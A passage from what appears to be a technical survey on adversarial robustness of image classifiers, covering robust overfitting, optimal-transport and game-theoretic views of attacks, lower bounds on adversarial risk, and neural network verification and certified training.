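| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% | 4.19 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% | 2.37 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% | 3.69 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% | 0.42 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% | 0.20 |
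| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% | 0.02 |

The networks trained with BETA hardly declined. But the method helps little if one keeps the best version of a network, as is common practice. At ten steps, BETA is 0.68 points ahead of PGD and 0.49 behind MART, although it has higher clean accuracy than both. It also needs far more computation than PGD or TRADES.

From these results, Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of the wrong surrogate and that the correct formulation is enough to solve it. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that BETA prevented the decline for one type of network on one dataset at one budget. BETA differs from PGD training both in its objective and in running an attack towards every wrong class, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

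Other findings are hard to explain by a single cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) lists data augmentation and methods that favour flat regions of the loss among the remedies for robust overfitting, and neither requires changing the attacker's objective. It also reports that the decline is much milder at a budget of 2/255 than at 8/255. This is consistent with the surrogate explanation, since small perturbations can seldom spread a model's probability over many classes, but it is also consistent with other explanations.

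*PRBench* (2025), which still describes robust overfitting as a significant problem, reviews an explanation that attributes it to the maximisation. Theorists often assume that in ordinary training a small change in θ changes the gradient only slightly. In adversarial training the gradient can jump, because a tiny change in θ may change which perturbation is worst. The slope of |θ|, which is the larger of θ and −θ, similarly jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The theory adds a term for these jumps to its bound on the gap between training and test performance. An attacker who maximises the negative margin can switch perturbations just as abruptly, so by this explanation BETA should overfit too, unless its jumps are smaller.

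A two-class task would help to settle whether the mismatch causes robust overfitting. With two classes, cross-entropy and the negative margin rank all perturbations in the same order, so the mismatch disappears. If the mismatch is the cause, ordinary PGD training should then show no robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues experimented only on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

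## Attack and defence as a game over distributions

So far, the attacker has taken one input at a time and looked for its worst perturbation. One can also describe the same attack as a single choice about all the data. Natural examples come from a distribution P, and the attacker replaces it with another distribution Q, which supplies the classifier's inputs. This description doesn't change the attacker's power, but it lets researchers use results from game theory and from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

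### Moving every point at once

A coupling of P and Q specifies how much probability to move from each point x to each point x′ to turn P into Q. The attacker may choose any Q that some coupling can produce without changing a label or moving any probability further than ε. Let 𝒜(P) be the set of these distributions. A coupling may split the probability at a point, for example by sending half to the left and half to the right, which amounts to choosing the perturbation at random.

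Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, and Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved versions of the following equality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{loss}(\theta,x',y)\right] = \max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}(P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim Q}\left[\mathrm{loss}(\theta,x',y)\right]$$

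The left side is the usual adversarial risk. The right side is at least as large, because moving every point to its worst position gives an allowed Q. It cannot be larger, because any allowed Q moves each point only within its own ball, and the average loss over the places it sends that point is at most the worst loss in the ball. The full proofs also address the possibility that the worst-case loss is too irregular a function of x to have a well-defined average.

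The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest r for which some coupling moves no probability mass further than r. The set 𝒜(P) is therefore the ball of radius ε around P when this distance is applied to each class separately. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions near the data distribution, and adversarial training is the special case where that set is this ball.

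Much of the work on distributionally robust optimisation uses a different ball, which limits the average distance moved instead of the largest. With ten equally likely inputs and an average budget of 0.1, an attacker could move one input by 1 and none of the others. An attacker limited only on average can do everything that the pointwise attacker can, and more. Suppose class A always sits at 0, class B is uniform between 0 and 1, the classes are equally likely, and ε is 1/4. An attacker limited on average can spread both classes evenly between 0 and 1/2, so every classifier has an error of 1/2. Against the pointwise attacker, a classifier that answers A up to 1/4 and B beyond it errs only on points of class B that started at or below 1/2, so its error is 1/4.

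Pydi and Jog illustrate the difference with the same two classes but a budget of 3/4, and they give the pointwise attacker's risk as 3/8. That figure is wrong, because the pointwise attacker can move every point to 0.5 and force an error of 1/2. The two attackers are therefore equally strong at that budget.

### Charging the attacker for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the limit on distance with a price. Let c(x, x′) be the cost of moving from x to x′, for instance the squared distance, and let γ be the price per unit of cost. The attacker then decides separately for each point how far it is worth moving:

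$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{x'}\ \mathrm{loss}(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,c(x,x')\right]$$

Suppose two inputs are equally likely, and the loss rises at a constant rate of 1 around the first and 3 around the second. If the penalty is the squared distance multiplied by γ = 5, moving an input by δ gives the attacker a net gain of δ − 5δ² at the first and 3δ − 5δ² at the second. The attacker therefore does best by moving the first input by 0.1 and the second by 0.3, whereas under a fixed per-input budget the attacker would move both equally far.

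The penalty on perturbation size can also make the inner problem easy to solve. If the loss is smooth, its upward curvature is bounded, and a large enough penalty outweighs it. The attacker's objective then has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find. PGD has no such guarantee when it attacks a neural network under a fixed perturbation budget.

Solving the penalised problem also bounds the expected loss, which is at most the penalised value plus γρ if the attack's average cost is at most ρ. In the example, the penalised objective rises by 0.25 on average and the attack's average cost is 0.05, so the expected loss can rise by at most 0.25 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is exactly how much the moves of 0.1 and 0.3 raise it.

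Sinha and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses, their training procedure achieves moderate robustness with little extra computation or data, and that the guarantee extends to new data from the same distribution. The robustness is moderate because a large penalty on perturbations permits only small ones. The guarantee concerns the average loss, so it does not certify any particular input.

### Who moves first

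In the min-max problem, the defender fixes the model and the attacker responds to it. One can also reverse the order, so that the attacker commits to a Q and the defender then picks the best model for it. Whoever moves second has more information, so the risk when the attacker moves first is never higher than when the defender does:

$$\max_Q\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\mathrm{loss}] \ \le\ \min_\theta\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\mathrm{loss}]$$

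The difference between the two sides is the duality gap. Both players use the same loss here, unlike in the non-zero-sum formulation of the previous section.

*Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) shows how much the order of moves matters. An undefended network misclassified 2.6% of clean MNIST digits and 98.3% of digits attacked with the fast gradient sign method, with pixel values from −1 to 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.3. After the network was retrained on a mixture of clean and attacked digits, its error on attacks made against the old network fell to 1.5%, but new attacks computed against the retrained network worked again. Over 80 rounds of this cycle, each network resisted the attack it had just trained on, but not necessarily earlier or later ones. An error rate describes a particular pair of attack and defence, and a low one may only mean that the defence was trained after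 the attack was computed.

Hamm and Mehra anticipated the next attack by including the attack's dependence on the model's parameters in the training gradient. For a one-step attack, this amounts to adding a penalty on the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. The resulting network was more robust to gradient attacks overall than any network from the 80 rounds, but it was still vulnerable to perturbations from a second neural network trained to produce them.

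### The smallest game with a gap

The motivating example of Meunier and colleagues contains a small game with one input, x = 0, whose correct class is −1. The attacker can move the input by up to 1 in either direction. The defender has only two classifiers, L, which misclassifies inputs left of −1/2, and R, which misclassifies inputs right of 1/2.

| Attacker's move | Error of L | Error of R | Error of a fair coin between L and R |
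|---|---|---|---|
| To −1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| To +1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

If the defender commits to either classifier, the attacker moves the input to where that classifier is wrong, and the risk is 1. If the defender chooses between them with a fair coin, the risk is 1/2 wherever the attacker moves the input. If the attacker chooses the Q that puts half the probability at −1 and half at +1, both classifiers have a risk of 1/2. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so these two randomised strategies form a mixed Nash equilibrium. If the defender cannot randomise, the risk is 1 when the defender moves first and 1/2 when the attacker moves first, so the duality gap is 1/2.

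Randomising the defence helps only if the attacker has to choose the perturbation without knowing the random outcome. An attacker who can resubmit the same input until one attempt succeeds would soon defeat the defence.

Meunier and colleagues proved that randomisation closes the gap in general. If μ is a probability distribution over models, then

$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}(P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\ (x,y)\sim Q}\left[\mathrm{loss}(\theta,x,y)\right] = \max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}(P)}\inf_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\ (x,y)\sim Q}\left[\mathrm{loss}(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

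where inf is the lowest value the defender can reach or approach. The theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and some fixed maximum, and that wherever the loss jumps as the input changes, it takes the higher value at the jump. The error count meets both conditions if the model's scores are continuous and ties count as errors. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so the theorem covers it only if something else bounds it, such as a limit on the size of the logits.

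Under these assumptions, a best Q always exists. A best mixture of models always exists if the list of models is finite. Otherwise it may not exist, but the defender can still get as close as desired to the optimal risk.

The proof relies on the distributional formulation. The expected loss is linear in Q and in μ, and a mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed, so the game has the convex structure that such theorems require. The loss of a neural network lacks this structure in θ. The theorem implies that an attacker who does not know the defender's mixture can still choose a Q that does as much damage as possible, but it does not provide a practical way to find that Q.

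### How much randomisation helps

In the small game, the defender gains from randomising only because the two classifiers are so poor. A model that always answers −1 would never err. Meunier and colleagues' full example adds a second, equally common class with half its points at −1 and half at +1. Either classifier alone then has a risk of 1, and choosing between them by coin toss reduces it to 3/4. But a model that gives the same answer everywhere has a risk of only 1/2. Kim and Kwon (2026) note in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* that with two classes and no restriction on the classifier, some deterministic classifier is always optimal.

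Real defenders' choices are restricted, so mixtures may still be useful. Meunier and colleagues find good weights for a list of models by repeatedly attacking the current mixture, lowering each model's weight in proportion to its loss, and projecting the weights back to a sum of 1. This resembles the min-max attack on several models described earlier, except that the defender controls the weights. If the small game starts with weights of (0.8, 0.2) on L and R, the attacker moves left and the losses are 1 and 0. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (0.75, 0.25), and after five more rounds they reach (0.5, 0.5).

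If the attacks are exact, the best mixture found in T rounds is within 2M√(L/T) of the optimum, where L is the number of models and M is the maximum loss. With four models and the 0-1 loss, for which M = 1, 10,000 rounds are enough to come within 0.04. Exact attacks on mixtures of neural networks are usually infeasible, so Meunier and colleagues used PGD when they trained mixtures on CIFAR-10.

The mixtures of ResNet-18 networks had robust accuracy more than one percentage point higher than a single adversarially trained network at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Each network in a mixture received as many passes through the data as the single network, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of randomisation from that of extra training.

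### An equilibrium between a known attack and a known defence

The theorem does not describe the equilibrium strategies. Pal and Vidal, in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found them explicitly for a simpler game. The attacker and the defender simultaneously add perturbations to the input, each of ℓ2 size at most ε. The attacker can choose a different perturbation for each input, but the defender must use the same shift v for all of them, or draw v at random without looking at the input. The attacker wins if the predicted class changes.

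Pal and Vidal also assume that the decision boundary is flat near each input, so only movement towards or away from it matters. The attacker then does best by moving the input the full distance ε straight towards the boundary, whatever shift the defender uses. This attack is the ℓ2 version of the fast gradient sign method. The defender's best reply is a shift that leaves as many inputs as possible too far from the boundary for the attack to reach it.

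Suppose a one-dimensional classifier has its boundary at 0, the attacker's budget is 1, and the inputs are −2, −1.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With no defence, the attacker can change the prediction for the last two, so robust accuracy is 50%. If the defender shifts every input by 0.7, the inputs become −1.3, −0.5, 1.1 and 1.3, and the attacker can change the prediction only for the second. The best robust accuracy from a single shift is 75%, because protecting both positive inputs requires a shift of at least 0.6, while protecting the input at −1.2 requires a shift of at most 0.2.

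Pal and Vidal call the defence randomised smoothing because it may draw v at random from the best shifts, but using the same one every time works equally well. Adding the same v to every input has the same effect as moving the decision boundary. The next section covers Cohen-style randomised smoothing, a different method that adds Gaussian noise and provides certificates.

On pairs of MNIST digits, the defence raised average accuracy from 53.3% to 71.2% under the equilibrium attack, and from 71.9% to 94.0% under PGD. These experiments used a version of the network with a flattened boundary around each input, so they tested the defence in conditions where the theory already applies. The flatness assumption requires every input to be at least 2ε away from any place where the network's boundary bends. Pal and Vidal defend it on the grounds that these places have no volume, but the region within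 2ε of them does have volume.

### A limit on every classifier

Optimal transport gives a lower bound on adversarial risk that holds for every classifier. The bound builds on the earlier midpoint argument that if two examples from different classes are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can make any classifier err on at least one of them.

Suppose ε = 1 and each class has four equally likely points on a line:

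| Class | Points |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 5 |
| B | 6.5, 10, 11, 12 |

The points at 5 and 6.5 are the only two from different classes that lie within a distance of 2 of each other. The attacker can move both to 5.75, so every classifier has an error rate of at least one in eight. A classifier with its threshold at 4 achieves this minimum, because it misclassifies the point at 5 but classifies the other seven correctly wherever the attacker moves them.

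When there are more close pairs, the lower bound is the largest number of pairs that share no points. Pairs that share a point don't add to the bound, because if the point at 5 were close to three points of class B, the classifier could still give up on that point alone. By König's theorem, the bound equals the size of the smallest set of points that includes at least one from every close pair. Once the classifier gives up on the points in that set, no two of the remaining balls from different classes overlap. It can therefore label all of those balls correctly, which makes the bound exact.

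Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved this for general distributions, and Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof. For two equally likely classes, the lowest possible adversarial risk is

$$R^*_\varepsilon = \tfrac12\left(1-D_\varepsilon\right), \qquad D_\varepsilon = \min_{\pi}\ \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\left[\|x-x'\|>2\varepsilon\right]$$

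Here π ranges over couplings of the two classes, so D is the share of probability that even the best coupling cannot pair within 2ε. In the example, D is 3/4, which gives R* = 1/8. If D is zero, no classifier beats guessing. Pydi and Jog show that D is zero exactly when the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the classes is at most 2ε.

The formula also gives exact answers for some continuous distributions. Bhagoji and colleagues solved it for two bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes with the same covariance and opposite means, μ and −μ. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in every input, and μ is 1.5 in one input and 0.2 in each of 100 others. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can erase the difference between the classes in all 100 weak inputs, so the best defence ignores them:

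| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without attack (uses all inputs) | 0.6% | 21.8% |
| Best under attack (uses only the strong input) | 6.7% | 9.7% |

The weak inputs are useful until an attacker perturbs them. In this case the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the data and the perturbation set, so better training cannot remove it. The trade-off would disappear if the attacker's norm matched the shape of the noise, because the same classifier would then be optimal at every budget.

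### Transport bounds on real images

To apply the bound to images, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, found the pairs within 2ε of each other, and ran a standard matching algorithm. They compared the result with adversarially trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, under ℓ2 attacks. The networks made more errors than the bound requires, and the difference grew with the budget. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

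The gap does not show that the networks were badly trained, because the bound allows the classifier to be any function, including one that memorises the sample. The bound also tends to be too low for the full distribution, because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance features of that sample.

At the usual ℓ∞ budget, the bound is zero for CIFAR-10, because the distances that Risse and colleagues measured between images from different classes are too large for perturbations to make any two of them coincide. Overlap between the classes in the dataset therefore does not explain why networks make so many errors under attack.

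### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, an attacker may be able to move three or more examples to the same point, so counting pairs is no longer enough. Suppose there are three classes with one point each, at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.9, and an ℓ2 budget of 1. The attacker can move any two points to the same place, but not all three, because the centre is 1.10 from each corner. A deterministic classifier can protect only one class, so its risk is 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two possible classes with equal probability wherever the radius-1 balls around two points overlap has a risk of 1/2, so randomisation helps here even though the defender may use any classifier.

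The exact bound comes from a small optimisation problem. Let ψᵢ be the classifier's guaranteed probability of labelling example i correctly. If the attacker can move a group of examples from different classes to the same point, their ψ values add up to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities at that point do. In the triangle, each pair of ψ values adds up to at most 1, so the average ψ is at most 1/2.

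Earlier work had solved this problem only for the error count. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extended the solution to convex losses in general, including cross-entropy, which most people train with. With a fixed budget, the constraints stay the same, and the objective becomes the average of −ln ψᵢ. In the triangle, this gives a lower bound of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on the adversarial cross-entropy. The old bound of 0.5 also holds for cross-entropy, because −ln ψ is never less than 1 − ψ, but it is looser.

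They computed the new bounds for 200 MNIST images, 50 from each of four digits. That sample contains 15,000 cross-class pairs, 500,000 triples and 6.25 million groups of four that might meet. They therefore considered only groups from at most two or three classes, which still gives valid bounds because leaving out a constraint can only lower them. At small budgets, including triples made little difference. For cross-entropy with large ℓ∞ budgets, their solver did not converge within its step limit.

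### Error bars for the lowest possible risk

Since researchers compute these bounds from samples, they need to know how far an estimate may be from the true value. Kim and Kwon proved two central limit theorems for the lowest possible adversarial risk. The first shows that the estimate from n examples is approximately normally distributed around its own mean, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. That mean may differ from the true risk, since estimates from samples tend to be too low. The second theorem is centred on the true risk, but for data with a specified kind of random noise added.

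Neither theorem covers the standard attacker with a fixed budget. Kim and Kwon show why with three equally likely classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), under an ℓ1 budget of 1. The attacker can move all three to (0, 0), so the lowest possible risk is 2/3. If the third point starts any further left, the attacker can no longer move it to the same place as either of the others, and the lowest possible risk drops to 1/3. A sample very close to the true distribution can therefore give a very different value for the lowest possible risk.

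Their theorems instead require a cost that rises smoothly with distance, such as (distance/ε)ᵖ with p greater than 1, as in the penalised problem of Sinha and colleagues. A large p approximates a fixed budget. The theorems also require the dual problem to have a unique solution, which determines the width of the bell curve. Kim and Kwon proved that the solution is usually unique for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, but they assume uniqueness for more than two classes.

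Kim and Kwon also bound the gap in performance between a robust classifier computed from n examples and the best one for the full distribution. With d ≥ 3 inputs, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many examples. That is far too many to collect for images with thousands of inputs, but if the data occupy a region of much lower dimension, a second version of the bound depends on that dimension instead.

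### Robustness as a short boundary

The distributional view also explains geometrically which classifiers adversarial training favours. In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) interpret the boundary error from the previous section as ε times a kind of perimeter.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a unit square, and those near the decision boundary are split equally between the two classes. A straight boundary across the square has length 1, so with ε = 0.05, 10% of inputs lie within ε of it. The classifier gets half of these right, so the boundary error is 5%. A wavy boundary twice as long has a boundary error of about 10%, provided the waves are wide compared with ε. Adversarial training therefore penalises long boundaries, and penalises them more where data are dense.

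This perimeter is "nonlocal" because it depends on everything within ε of the boundary. An ordinary perimeter grows without limit as the classifier divides the square into ever thinner stripes, but boundary error cannot exceed 1.

The same idea applies to a classifier with a continuous output u(x), the probability that it gives to class 1. The perimeter then becomes a total variation, a measure of how much a function rises and falls:

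$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\frac1\varepsilon\int\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}u(x')-u(x)\right]d\rho_0(x)+\frac1\varepsilon\int\left[u(x)-\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}u(x')\right]d\rho_1(x)$$

Here ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the distributions of the two classes, each weighted by how common the class is. If the loss is |u(x) − y|, the adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk plus ε TV(u). This is convex in u, but not in the parameters of a neural network.

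Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, studied adversarial training as ε shrinks to zero. Under certain conditions, it then selects, from the classifiers with the lowest ordinary error, one with the smallest weighted perimeter. For example, if both classes are equally likely throughout some region, every way of labelling that region is equally accurate. Ordinary training does not distinguish between these labellings, but adversarial training with a very small ε favours the one with the shortest boundary.

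The maximum and minimum in the formula create kinks, so the total variation has no ordinary gradient at many u. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, handle this by describing the attack as a random step of length at most ε. The largest value of u within reach of x equals the largest average of u over such random steps, and each average is linear in u. Suppose an example of class 0 can stay where it is, with u = 0.5, or move left or right to a point with u = 0.9. Any random choice between left and right is then a worst attack, and each choice of probabilities gives a different subgradient, a substitute for the gradient at a kink.

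When there are ties of this kind, Danskin's theorem does not give the defender a single gradient. Bungert and Schmitt characterise all subgradients for continuous u and show how to write the total variation as a maximum over random steps. Image denoising algorithms have long used a similar formula for ordinary total variation. These algorithms alternate between the two sides of a min-max problem and provably converge. Bungert and Schmitt point out that the same approach could apply to adversarial training when u can be any function. For functions with jumps, which include the natural solutions of the problem, the best random step usually does not exist, and Bungert and Schmitt can describe subgradients only as limits.

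## Proving that no adversarial example exists

The transport bounds in the previous section hold for every classifier at once. Someone who deploys a particular network needs a statement about that network, and a failed attack doesn't provide one. The attacker tries to show that some allowed perturbation makes the margin m zero or negative:

$$\exists\,\delta\in\Delta:\ m(x+\delta)\le 0$$

The verifier tries to show the opposite, which is a statement about every allowed perturbation:

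$$\forall\,\delta\in\Delta:\ m(x+\delta)>0$$

The attacker and the verifier both work on minimising the margin over Δ. The attacker needs only a single point with a low margin, which gives an upper bound on the minimum, while the verifier needs a lower bound above zero. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that, in practice, verifiers pose the attacker's question and try to show that it has no solution.

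A verifier is complete if it produces a counterexample whenever one exists, and incomplete if it may return "unknown" instead. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that a complete verifier can also find the distance to the nearest error with the halving search described earlier. It stresses that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a model that is wrong at x may be provably wrong throughout the ball. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a proof of stability, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

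### An exact encoding

Suppose a model has two inputs and two classes. The correct class always scores 2.5, and the other class scores

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. At x = (0, 0) with an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the attacker can reach every point of the box [−1, 1]². The model has no adversarial example there if f stays below 2.5 on the whole box.

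It does, because the maximum of f on the box is 2. Where both units are active (their inputs are positive), f equals 2x₁. Where only one is active, f equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. None of these exceeds 2 on the box. Two units have at most four on-off patterns, but k units can have up to 2ᵏ, so larger networks need a more systematic method.

One such method turns each unit into linear constraints and one yes-or-no variable. Let z be the unit's input and h its output, and suppose that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then h = ReLU(z) exactly when some a satisfies

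$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

If a = 1, the constraints force h = z, which requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, they force h = 0, which requires z ≤ 0. The rest of the network is already linear, so maximising f becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial solvers can handle. A unit whose input cannot change sign within the box is called stable and needs no variable a. The solving time therefore depends mainly on the number of unstable units, and in the worst case it grows exponentially, since the problem is NP-complete.

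### Relaxations

A solver can drop the requirement that a be 0 or 1 and allow any value in between. Eliminating a from the constraints then leaves

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

On a graph of h against z, these constraints describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle contains the true kinked line and some points that the unit can never produce. Finding the maximum is now a linear program, which is much easier to solve. The relaxed problem includes every output the true network can produce, so its maximum is an upper bound on f.

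In the example, both units have inputs between −2 and 2, so each output is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

$$f(x)\le \frac{(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)}{2}+2 = x_1+2\le 3$$

The true maximum is 2, so this bound is valid but too loose to show that f stays below 2.5.

A cheaper and looser method, interval bound propagation, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit. For a layer y = Wx + b, let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. If the layer's inputs lie between l and u, its outputs lie between

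$$W^{+}l+W^{-}u+b \qquad\text{and}\qquad W^{+}u+W^{-}l+b$$

A ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. In the example, each unit's output lies between 0 and 2, so the bound on f is 4. Reaching 4 would require x₂ to be 1 in one unit and −1 in the other. Interval bounds don't account for this conflict because they don't record how units depend on the same inputs.

Such errors build up with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a verifier's work between two graphics processors, which forced them to use interval bounds in parts of the network. On a network with two layers of 256 units, the final bounds matched the usual ones to within rounding error. They differed by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six.

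The usual bounds in that comparison came from CROWN, which works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with a straight line above or below it until the whole bound is a linear function of the input. For the upper bound in the example, it gets x₁ + 2, where x₂ has cancelled. For the lower bound, it can use any line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1. With the same slope for both units, f is at least 2λx₁, which is at least −2λ on the box. A slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −2, while a slope of 0 gives 0, the true minimum. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. Both versions consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors far better than linear programming does.

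### The convex barrier

No choice of slopes brings the upper bound in the example below 3. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, where they described a large family of verifiers that replace each unit separately with a convex set. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains a ReLU's true behaviour between l and u. So, given the same l and u for every unit, no verifier in the family can give a tighter bound than the linear program with triangles.

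"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" (Salman et al., 2019) reports experiments that used more than 22 CPU-years to solve exactly the tightest convex relaxation that treats each unit separately, for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The exact solutions were only slightly closer to the results of PGD attacks than the approximate solutions from faster verifiers. This suggests that most of the looseness comes from relaxing units one at a time, not from solving the relaxation approximately.

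The example shows how this happens. At x = (1, 0), both units have an input of 1 and should output 1, but the triangle allows each to output 1.5. That value is a weighted average of a unit's behaviour at z = 2 and z = −2. The first unit has an input of 2 only at (1, 1), and the second only at (1, −1), so they can't both be there at once. A constraint on the two outputs together repairs the bound:

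$$h_1+h_2\le x_1+1$$

The true network satisfies this constraint at all four corners of the box. Because f is convex, the constraint also holds everywhere in between, so f is at most 2. Such constraints are called cutting planes, and the strongest current verifiers generate them automatically.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can also get past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases. Within a case where a unit is known to be on or off, the unit is linear and needs no relaxation. The verifier computes a bound for each case and splits again only if the bound is still too loose. To prove that f stays below 2.5, it starts with the first unit:

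| Case | What remains of f | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | Both units relaxed | 3 | Split on the first unit |
| First unit off | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 2 | Done |
| First unit on | x₁ + x₂, plus the second unit relaxed | 3 | Split on the second unit |
| First unit on, second off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | Done |
| Both units on | 2x₁ | 2 | Done |

The three finished cases cover the box, and f is at most 2 in each, so the proof is complete. The verifier never had to split the case where the first unit was off. Good bounds save work because settling a case early removes all the cases below it. If the claim had been that f stays below 1.9, splitting could not have proved it, and the search would eventually have reached a counterexample such as (1, 0).

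A verifier can split the input box instead. Cutting the range of x₂ into four equal pieces gives triangle bounds of 2.4 on the outer pieces and 2.3 on the inner ones, which also proves the claim. This works well for controllers with a few inputs, but the number of pieces needed to cut every input grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on units.

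The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods and bounds thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor. When a case fixes a unit as on or off, the verifier includes that constraint in the bound through a multiplier β, which it adjusts along with the slopes. It therefore doesn't have to solve a linear program for every case.

### Certified training

Verification is easier if the network was trained with it in mind. Adversarial training solves the inner problem with an attack, which gives a lower bound on the worst loss. Certified training uses an upper bound from an incomplete verifier instead. Let $\underline{m}_j$ be a proven lower bound on the correct class's lead over class j throughout Δ. Then

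$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathrm{loss}(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big)$$

Lowering the right-hand side limits the true worst loss, whatever the attacker does. If it falls below ln 2, every lower bound $\underline{m}_j$ is positive and the training example is provably robust. In the two-input model, the various answers to the inner problem compare as follows:

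| Method | Highest f | Lowest margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that stops at (0.5, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Exact solution | 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Triangle relaxation | 3 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Interval bounds | 4 | −1.5 | 1.70 |

The best current training methods rely on interval bounds, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) points out, even though one would expect tighter bounds to train better networks. This may be partly because training changes the network as well as the bound. The function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁) has the same maximum as f, and interval bounds give that maximum exactly, because both units peak at the same input. Training can push a network towards this kind of structure, but the restriction makes the network far less accurate on unperturbed images than an ordinary one.

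Because loose bounds can make training unstable, the first methods started from the ordinary loss and increased both ε and the weight on the certified loss over many passes through the data. Two newer methods reduce the influence of the loose bounds permanently. SABR runs PGD to find a promising point and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the certified loss and the loss under attack:

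$$\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{certified}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{attack}}$$

Neither quantity is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst loss. With α = 0.1, the interval and attack losses in the table average to 0.35, below the true value of 0.47. This doesn't invalidate the final certificates, because a complete verifier checks the trained network separately.

Kaulen and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons depended too much on how carefully each group tuned its own method. They tuned four methods automatically in the same way, with 300 training runs per method and benchmark, and compared the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, the older method CROWN-IBP improved from its published 67.6% ordinary and 57.1% certified accuracy to 76.3% and 60.9%. At 8/255, all four methods performed similarly, so years of newer methods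 had brought little progress at that budget.

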